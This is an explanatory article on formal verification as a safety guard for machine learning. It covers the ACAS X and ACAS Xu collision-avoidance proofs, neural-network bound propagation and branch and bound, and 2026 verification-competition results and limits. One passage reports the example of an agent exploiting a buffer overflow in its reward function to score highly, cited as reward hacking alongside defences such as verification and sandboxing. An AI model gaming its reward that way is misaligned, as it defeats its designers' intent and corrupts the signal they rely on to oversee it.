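# Formal verification as a safety guard for machine learning systems

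## What is formal verification, and why was it proposed as a guard for learning systems?

Formal verification means proving, mathematically or algorithmically, that a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and software engineers have used it on device drivers and on a complete operating-system kernel, seL4. In 2015 and 2016, several groups of AI researchers proposed it as a guard for machine learning systems, whose behaviour is learned from data and can go wrong on inputs that nobody tested beforehand.

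A verifier needs three inputs, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) labels S, E and Φ. S is a model of the system, E is a model of its environment, and Φ is the specification, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier determines whether S satisfies Φ in E. If it does, some tools produce a proof that others can check. Verifiers usually report a failure with a counterexample, a concrete input or run that violates the specification.

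For a lift whose doors must stay shut between floors, S is the control program, E describes the motor, the door sensors and passengers who may press any button at any moment, and Φ is the statement that the doors are never open while the cabin is away from a floor. A tester might try a few thousand orders of button presses, whereas verification covers all possible orders at once, including those no tester would think of. However, the result holds only for the models. If a real door sensor can stick and E doesn't include sticking sensors, the doors may still open between floors even though the proof is valid.

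### A precedent from aviation

The example AI researchers had in mind came from air traffic. Large passenger aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing a successor, ACAS X. Engineers had designed TCAS from the geometry of flight paths, whereas ACAS X bases its advice on a large table of scores that a computer optimised against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In flight, the system looks up the current positions and speeds in the table, interpolates between entries and issues the advisory with the best score. It is meant to prevent a "near mid-air collision", in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

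ACAS X is a cyber-physical system, meaning software joined to a physical process that it senses and controls. Verifying it directly was infeasible because its table divides a five-dimensional space into more than 29 million interpolation regions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues instead worked out where each advisory is safe and proved that result before examining what the table advises.

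Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or harder until the aircraft reaches that rate. The gentlest obedient response traces a parabola and then a straight climb, and every other obedient response stays on or above that curve. Let r be the horizontal distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), v the closing speed, h the intruder's height relative to one's own starting height, and c(t) the height of the curve after t seconds. The advisory is safe if, at every future time t,

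|r − v·t| > 500 feet, or h − c(t) < −100 feet.

The intruder must always be far enough to the side or far enough below. If the aircraft is flying level and the intruder is at the same height, the curve passes 100 feet about 5.6 seconds after the advisory. At a closing speed of 800 feet per second, the climb is therefore safe only if the two aircraft are at least about 4,950 feet apart when it begins.

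The proof is about a small program that runs in a loop. On each pass, the collision-avoidance system keeps its current advisory or picks any new one that meets the safety condition. The pilot chooses any acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move according to differential equations. The theorem has the form p → [α]q, which means that if p holds at the start, then q holds after every possible run of the program α. Here p includes the requirement that the intruder starts in the safe region, and q is the condition that no near mid-air collision occurs. Jeannin and colleagues proved the theorem with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion.

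They then proved a second version for pilots who react late and may steer the wrong way in the meantime. This change to E alone raises the 5.6 seconds in the example to about 45 if the pilot may first accelerate downward at half of gravity for five seconds.

In these theorems, S stands for any advisory system that keeps to the safe regions. Jeannin and colleagues checked separately whether ACAS X keeps to them, and found that it mostly does. They compared the advice in the July 2014 table with the safe regions in 4,461,600 head-on situations, assuming an immediate reaction. The advice failed the safety condition in 44,306 of them (1.0 percent, though the paper prints 1.2). In 11,524 of those, the intruder was already too close for any advice to help. In the other 32,782, a different advisory would have been provably safe.

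Later that year, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to 648.6 billion grid points, nearly all of a newer table. With a three-second pilot delay, at 97.7 percent of the points either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory would have been. The other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples for which a better advisory existed. In one counterexample, found by assuming no pilot delay instead, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above descends at the same rate. Without an advisory, the two would cross safely. The table advises "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys levels off into the intruder's path about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began to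 improve.

Not every counterexample was a real danger, because in the model the pilot follows an advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a moment later. Simulation had independently revealed some of the same faults, but it only samples encounters and could not have accounted for every point in the table.

### The proposals for learning systems

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had already called for verified AI in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016, first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015). They separate verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behaviour satisfies requirements ψ", and a verified agent can still do harm if the assumptions are false in the real world, as they would be if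 an intruder aircraft turned, or if the requirement is a bad one. Their example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which will empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again and again. A proof that the robot meets its requirement would be correct but would not rule out this behaviour. No one can prove that the requirement itself is right, because "desirable" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

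Russell and colleagues also recognized why learning makes verification harder. An ordinary program is proved correct relative to a known machine, but a robot acts in surroundings its designers only partly know. They hoped engineers could split an agent into components, prove guarantees for each and combine those guarantees, building on verified software such as seL4.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues give formal verification much less room in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016), which sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. They mention it only in two short remarks. One is in a list of ten possible defences against reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Their example is an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a common memory bug, in its reward function and exploits it to get an extremely high score. Under "Careful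 Engineering", they suggest that formal verification or practical testing of parts of the system would probably be valuable against such bugs, and that a sandbox could help isolate the agent from its reward signal, but they warn that this work will not catch every bug. They also briefly imagine a highly reliable "core" agent that could ensure reasonable behaviour from the rest.

The second remark comes in a survey of neighbouring research communities, where Amodei and colleagues praise a successful effort to "formally verify the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system". They add that the community behind it had not focused much on modern machine learning systems, for which formal verification is "often not feasible".

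They do not combine the two remarks into a research programme, although the two are compatible. Code that adds up a score is ordinary software, which verification tools could already handle in many cases. They thought the learned part of the agent was mostly beyond what these tools could verify.

The praise for aviation goes too far. Amodei and colleagues cite two papers for it. In one, the first ACAS X paper, Jeannin and colleagues write that "we are not analyzing the complete system". The other, by Loos, Renshaw and Platzer in 2013, concerns controllers that researchers had designed to be safe from the outset, not an industrial product. At the time, federal rules required aircraft to carry TCAS, and ACAS X was still in development.

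Jeannin and colleagues list substantial limits in their follow-up. The analysis assumes that both aircraft fly straight, the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and the sensors are perfect. The comparison leaves out the corrections that ACAS X computes in flight, such as those for nearness to the ground or coordination with a second equipped aircraft. It also covers only the grid points of the system's central table, and interpolation between them can select an advisory that isn't the best at any of the surrounding points. The team verified a set of safe regions for straight-line encounters, then used those regions to audit the table.

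Later work removed some of these restrictions. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues covered advice that a later advisory can correct, but conceded that their assumptions about flight paths "weaken the overall safety guarantees". In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer modelled the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions and may interfere, perhaps out of confusion. The earlier ACAS X proof took on the order of hundreds of hours of human interaction, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which automates one step of the work.

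Even so, the precedent was relevant to machine learning because an optimisation had produced the ACAS X table, and its developers could not tell how it would behave by inspecting it. Jeannin and colleagues thought that their sequence of modelling, proving and comparing might carry over to systems built by machine learning, and neural networks trained for collision avoidance later became a standard test case.

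### Five challenges and five principles

Seshia and colleagues published the first full research programme in July 2016, in response to a call from a workshop on AI safety at Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that AI is hard to verify because S, E and Φ must be written in a form that an algorithm can process efficiently. They name five challenges, answer each with a principle, and take most of their examples from self-driving cars.

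The first challenge is modeling the environment. When the environment is unknown, verifiers traditionally assume it can do anything within broad limits, as with the button-pressing passengers in the lift. For a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and assuming that the environment can do anything will produce so many spurious collisions that the results are worthless. Seshia and colleagues propose that designers extract the assumptions under which the car is provably safe, and choose ones that the car can monitor while it drives. Data from real and simulated driving would improve the model of E over time.

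They offer their neatest answer to the challenge of specification. Nobody knows how to formally define "recognises a pedestrian" for a module that receives camera images, so they advise specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. "Keeps a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to state and doesn't refer to any learned component. This makes Φ simple, but proving that the car keeps its distance still requires an assumption about how often, and in what conditions, the camera module misses a person. That assumption has to go into S or E.

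The learned component is also hard to verify. A neural network has thousands of parameters (the figure given at the time) and, unlike an ordinary program, may keep changing as new data arrives. The proposed remedy is to replace the network in proofs with a simpler abstraction that tracks uncertainty, and to have learning systems explain their predictions.

Verifying learning systems is also computationally hard. Progress in hardware verification depended on fast solvers for logical formulas, and nothing comparable existed for systems that combine learning, physics and probability. Some of the questions are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in all cases. One is whether a system with simple linear dynamics and discrete switches can ever reach a given state. Seshia and colleagues recommend randomised methods for generating test and training data. They also recommend methods that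 return a number, such as how close a run came to a violation, instead of the yes or no that older tools return.

The last challenge is to build systems that are correct by construction, with verification as part of the design. In one technique, a checker keeps giving a learner counterexamples until it finds no more. Seshia and colleagues expect full correctness by construction to be difficult or impossible in many settings, including autonomous driving. In those settings, they would add run-time checks and a simple, verified backup that can take over from the complex module.

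The original list of challenges, in the July 2016 text, did not include correct-by-construction design and treated the generation of training data as a separate challenge. The October 2017 revision made data generation part of the challenge about computation and added correct-by-construction design to the five, where it stayed in the 2020 and 2022 versions. The stated aim in 2016 was systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements. The 2017 abstract keeps that phrase, but the introduction uses the weaker "strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness", which the later versions adopt.

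Seshia and colleagues also count as formal verification some simulation methods, which search for violations of a formal specification without covering every case. Such a search can show that a system is unsafe, but it can also miss violations, which matters if it is used as a guard.

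## What can be proved about a trained neural network, and how?

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function f, built from additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps. A verifier can therefore reason about it even though nobody wrote it by hand. The usual query is whether f(x) satisfies a property ψ for every input x in a set X. Verifiers search X for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*.

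Someone has to write the property ψ, but nobody can formally define a task such as recognising a pedestrian, so verifiers check narrower properties. The most studied, according to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), is local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of a given one. Other properties concern safety, such as a robot never exceeding a speed limit.

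### One small network, three methods

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and the network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

A ReLU is a common neural-network unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a verifier must show that y never exceeds some limit. The true maximum of y is 2, reached whenever x1 = 1.

The cheapest method keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. For a general layer Wx + b whose inputs lie between l and u, the new limits are

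lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A ReLU then turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

The bound of 4 is correct but twice the real maximum. The first unit outputs 2 only if x2 = 1, and the second only if x2 = −1, so no input makes both output 2. Interval arithmetic does not track this dependence, and the error can grow quickly with depth. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the more precise intermediate bounds with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer one.

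Linear bounds preserve the connection by keeping x1 and x2 as symbols. If a ReLU's input z can be anywhere between a negative l and a positive u, its output lies between two straight lines:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Replacing both units with their upper lines gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

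The x2 terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Where a unit enters with a negative weight, an upper bound on the output needs the unit's lower line. The result is a pair of linear functions that enclose the network on all of X:

A_L·x + b_L ≤ f(x) ≤ A_U·x + b_U.

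The extremes of a linear function over a box are easy to find because they occur with each input at one end of its range. Some tools also adjust the slopes λ to tighten the resulting bounds.

Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, bounds that a network's outputs cannot exceed for any input in a given set. Both are sound, meaning that they never report a false property as proved. But if the limit in the example is 2.5, neither method can determine whether the network stays within it, because their bounds of 3 and 4 are both above 2.5.

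Branch and bound tightens the bound by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 + x2 is negative, the first unit outputs zero, and the upper line for the second gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, so that case needs no further splitting. If x1 + x2 is zero or positive, the first unit outputs x1 + x2 exactly, but the bound on y is still 3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x1 − x2. If x1 − x2 is zero or positive, y = 2·x1, and if it is negative, y = x1 + x2. Neither can exceed 2, so the bound is now exact.

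| Method | Bound on y | Is y ≤ 3.5? | Is y ≤ 2.5? | Is y ≤ 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Linear bounds | 3 | proved | unknown | unknown |
| Branch and bound | 2 | proved | proved | false, for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 |

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. This can take very long, because each additional unit may double the number of cases.

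### The first substantial proofs

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a complete method to networks with a realistic purpose. The networks were built for ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X that advises unmanned aircraft to turn instead of climb or descend. Its score table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so engineers had trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

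Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A separate network covers each pairing of one of the five possible previous advisories with one of nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

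Katz, Barrett and colleagues wrote ten properties. One requires a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left. In the formal version, "near" means 250 to 400 feet away, and "from the left" means a bearing roughly 11 to 23 degrees to the left, with the intruder flying within 0.3 degrees of the opposite course. The proof took more than five hours and covers every point in that region. However, the region is a small part of all possible encounters, and the team checked the property on only one of the 45 networks.

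The Reluplex tool extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs them as it searches. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the units, tighter bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

Across the ten properties, the team ran 171 queries, which produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples; five timed out. The slowest successful proof took just over two days. Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned a single property, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks were built to favour repeating their previous advice, so the fault in those cases lay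 in the specification. The remaining counterexample exposed a real discrepancy between a network and the original table. Simulations had also shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining.

*Reluplex* includes a proof that its method is sound and complete, but the program implementing it used floating-point arithmetic for speed, which introduces rounding errors. The team monitored these errors but acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness.

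The same networks are now a routine test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round of an annual competition. The round included 186 queries, covering four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. Tools had 116 seconds for each query. Three tools settled every query, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

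### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

None of these results shows that two aircraft will stay apart. A property such as "turn right if the intruder comes from the left" concerns a single moment. After each advisory, both aircraft move, and the network receives new inputs and may issue a different advisory. A series of sensible advisories can still end in a collision. To rule that out, a proof must cover the closed loop, meaning the controller and the physical system it steers, analysed together over time.

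In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source collision avoidance systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, one that advises climbs and descents and one that advises turns. For the vertical system, they divided the possible encounters into 653,600 small cells. A verification tool then computed which advisories the networks could give anywhere in each cell, which took 52.5 million queries but only 5.54 hours of processor time.

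The analysis then follows the encounter in steps of one second. It starts from every cell in which an encounter can begin and assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it. From the equations of motion, it computes where the aircraft could be a second later and marks every cell that this region touches. It repeats this until it marks a collision cell or the set of marked cells stops changing. If the set stops changing without including a collision cell, the modelled system is safe for all future time. The method is sound because it marks too many cells rather than too few, but this also means that a marked collision cell doesn't prove that a collision can happen.

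The vertical system passed, with the aircraft at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation. The vertical threshold for a near mid-air collision is 100 feet. The proof assumed that the intruder flew level and the pilot accelerated at set rates. It still held when the pilot's acceleration could vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction, but the guaranteed gap shrank to 101 feet. The proof failed when the variation reached 6 feet per second squared.

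The proof also failed with a three-second pilot delay, which shows why checking single advisories is not enough. If the intruder is just above, the network sensibly advises a descent. But a pilot still following an earlier instruction to climb may pass above the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. This can happen repeatedly. After Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against repeated reversals, the analysis found no reachable collision.

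Verifying the horizontal system took 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that the aircraft stay at least 1,046 feet apart, but only for fixed speeds, exact turn rates and an intruder that flies straight. With small variations in the turn rates, the proof failed until they retrained the networks to give warnings more readily. They could not prove safety with position errors of up to 5 percent, or when the intruder was as fast as the other aircraft. In general, no such proof is possible if the intruder can manoeuvre at least as well as the other aircraft, because it could chase that aircraft into a collision.

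This yes-or-no analysis classifies a system as unsafe even if the path to a collision is extremely unlikely. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) instead computes an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from each cell. The calculation assumes the worst advisory possible in the cell and the worst next cell for each random outcome. The limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

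### Proofs without a time limit

Many closed-loop tools check a system's behavior for only a fixed number of seconds, but a car's adaptive cruise control must be safe however long the journey lasts. Julian and Kochenderfer avoided this limit because their set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing, which may not happen for other systems.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take the time limit out of the network problem altogether. They start from a theorem that already covers the loop, such as the one by Jeannin and colleagues, which holds for any system whose advice stays within the safe regions. It is then enough to prove that

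if state x is in the invariant, the theorem permits the network's advice f(x).

The invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves as long as it follows permitted advice. The statement concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so a verifier needn't simulate any motion. If the statement is true for every x, the theorem's guarantee applies to the network for unlimited time.

Standard network verifiers accept only linear constraints, but the safe regions in the collision-avoidance problem have curved edges because an accelerating aircraft follows a parabola. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight segments, divide the problem into queries that standard verifiers can handle, and check each suspected counterexample against the true curve. Their method produced about 19,000 queries, while rewriting the problem in standard form could have produced up to 39 trillion.

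They applied it to eight collision-avoidance networks with 270 ReLU units each, one for every previous advisory except "clear of conflict". For intruders in level flight, two of the networks were safe, the ones used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes on a laptop processor. The other six were unsafe. Listing all their counterexamples took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one counterexample, the network used after a climb advisory issues a descent advisory, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

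This does not contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's result, because the two studies examine different networks and start from different states. Julian and Kochenderfer follow encounters from the moment the system begins to give advice, or from when an intruder appears far above or below. Teuber and colleagues require safe advice in every state of the invariant within the ranges they study, including states that better earlier advice might have avoided. This stricter requirement protects against more unexpected situations, but some of their counterexamples may be rare in flight.

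Even the two positive results have limits. Like Jeannin and colleagues' analysis, this one ignores "clear of conflict" advice, and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder could climb or descend. A separate experiment better shows what such proofs add to testing. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well in trials, but verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

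More recent work lets ordinary network verifiers handle closed-loop problems. One benchmark in the 2026 competition, called cersyve, combines a controller, a model of the physical system and a learned safety certificate into a single network. The certificate defines a set of states, and the verifier must show that the set contains no unsafe state and that the system never leaves it. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 12 queries, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The tasks are small, with two to six state variables. Another benchmark, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies to the original equations only as far as the network matches them. The competition's specification language also gained support for nonlinear constraints in 2026, and one of the new benchmarks is a nonlinear version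 of adaptive cruise control.

### Use in aviation

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate how long a component such as a bearing or pump will last. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they wear out instead of on a fixed schedule. The benchmark's three networks take several hundred sensor readings from successive moments and output a remaining lifetime.

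Collins specified three kinds of property. Robustness properties limit how far the estimate may move when 2 to 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent. Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift steadily. The third kind requires the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in certain ranges. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 queries, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17.

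Proofs about a network's inputs and outputs come closer to what an engineer needs for wear estimation than for collision avoidance, because a network that only estimates wear does not control anything from second to second. But the robustness and monotonicity properties cover only inputs near selected test points, and they can show that an estimate is stable without showing that it is accurate.

Collins says that safety-critical functions based on machine learning will need high-assurance design and verification methods to win approval from certification authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has studied formal methods as one source of such assurance, and in April 2023 it published a joint technical report with Collins, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The report shows the regulator's interest, but it does not certify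 a network or require formal proof for approval.

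## Why do the proofs not reach large models?

The aircraft networks in the previous section have about 13,000 parameters each, while even a small language model in current use has a billion or more. More computing power helps, but the computation needed for a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

### Exponentially many cases

Katz, Barrett and colleagues also proved in *Reluplex* that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but deciding whether any counterexample exists is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

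The proof translates one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. The unit

ReLU(c − a − b)

then outputs 1 if the clause is false (a = 0, b = 0, c = 1) and 0 otherwise. Let the network's first output, y1, be 1 minus the sum of these units over all clauses. It equals 1 only if every clause is true.

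The inputs of a network can also be fractions, which have no meaning in the formula. A second output detects them:

y2 = sum over all variables x of [ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)].

Each term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A verifier that could answer every such query quickly could also solve any 3-SAT formula quickly.

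Branch and bound may have to split on every undecided unit. A unit is undecided if its input can be positive or negative within the set under study, and n such units can produce 2^n cases. Thirty can produce more than a billion cases, and an ACAS Xu network can produce about 2 × 10^90 if all 300 of its units are undecided.

These are worst cases, and verifiers often avoid them because a few splits can decide many other units. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved them all. The difficulty depends on how many units stay undecided. Another benchmark shows this by rewriting networks to compute the same function with more undecided units, which makes the answer to each query harder to find without changing it. The two best tools still settled all 120 of its queries, while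 the tool placed third overall settled 94.

### Loose bounds and full memory

Deeper networks have more undecided units because bounds loosen from layer to layer. For interval arithmetic, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a growth rate of ρ^k after k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) of the weight matrix with each entry replaced by its absolute value. If ρ is 5, the intervals become about 125 times wider in three layers and more than 15,000 times wider in six. Linear bounds usually loosen more slowly, but each undecided unit still adds some slack.

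Linear bounds also use a lot of memory, since the verifier must store coefficients that link the network's outputs to the units of each layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights of that layer occupy about 4 GB, but the computation peaked at about 27 GB when it handled 2,048 queries at once. That is more than the 24 GB on the graphics processors that most entrants in the 2026 competition used.

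Splitting the layer between two processors halved the peak memory on each, but in deeper networks this scheme relies on intervals for some intermediate bounds and so loses precision. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried storing the weights in pieces and assembling each matrix only when the computation uses it. This gave the same bounds as a single processor, but peak memory fell by only 34 to 39 percent on wide networks. During branch and bound, the largest share of memory went to the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each unit, which storing the weights in pieces does not reduce.

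### The best tools in 2026

The competition's main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, came first, as it had every year since 2021. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 queries (94 percent), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The French tool PyRAT came third with 2,679. A year earlier, NeuralSAT had been second and PyRAT third, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

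Vibecheck, a new tool, came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 queries. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. (Bak is also a co-author of the competition report.) It ranked above tools that research groups had developed for years, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it in the main track. Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, so its success shows that AI can make verifiers much less work to build, but the exponential worst case remains.

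The 94 percent is also a generous figure, because almost a third of the queries concern two tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. Without them, α,β-CROWN's share is 91 percent. Its results on five of the benchmarks show that size alone does not determine difficulty:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
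| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, was the largest network in the competition. Each of its 18 queries tests whether the classification of one photograph can change when certain input values change, from those of a single pixel to all 150,528. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, including those in which every value may change, while Vibecheck proved 16 and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. The time limits averaged 20 minutes. A verifier can therefore handle a network with over a hundred million parameters, presumably because most of its units stay on or stay off under small changes to one image. But 18 proofs about individual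 photographs provide very little evidence of how the network treats other photographs.

The traffic-sign networks are about a hundredth of that size, yet no tool proved any of their 45 queries. The networks contain units that output only +1 or −1, so a slight change in a unit's input can flip its output. The queries also allow fairly large changes, of up to 15 brightness steps. The property was false for 36 of the queries.

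Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also harder to verify because their attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. If x and y can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the product xy is 0 when both are 0, but the tightest linear bounds at that point still allow anything from −1 to 1. Huang, Wei and colleagues, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, tighten such bounds with adjustable parameters and settle many queries that earlier methods could not. Transformers also contain smooth curves where older networks have ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU into two cases makes each case exactly linear, but splitting a smooth curve leaves pieces that are still curved.

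The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The networks classified about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the queries allowed changes of a single brightness step. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsettled.

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but some of them may be wrong. The organisers can refute a false proof only by finding a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which they could find one. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks and placed tenth overall.

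### The price of provable robustness

Developers can train networks that are easier to verify instead of waiting for better verifiers. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves locally robust. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way for the 2026 competition and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs. A radius of 2/255 means that each colour value may change by up to two of its 255 steps.

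| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

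Protection against larger changes reduces accuracy. At 8/255, which is still a slight change to a photograph, the networks misclassify more than 40 percent of unaltered images, and the verifier can certify only about 35 percent of all images.

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, which makes the results hard to interpret. At 2/255, the wide network has better standard accuracy than the normal network but worse certified accuracy. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.6 percent, against 72.6 for the normal network, so these figures don't show which network is more robust. Kaulen argues that better training methods will have little practical value if verifiers can't establish the resulting guarantees in a reasonable time. On a sample of 60 queries chosen to include many hard ones, the best tool in the competition settled 38.

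### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate had 955, largely because of a last-minute bug in its counterexample output. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58, while α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. These counts include both false proofs and invalid or missing counterexamples, which are less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network. SobolBox, which had two, estimates a network's range of outputs from samples, and its developer says that its "proved" verdicts are not sound.

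The counts may also be too low, because a false proof passes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks are designed to expose such errors. The designer of the 3-SAT networks knew the answers in advance, and SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. Eight of NeuralSAT's errors and α,β-CROWN's only error occurred on SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had proposed.

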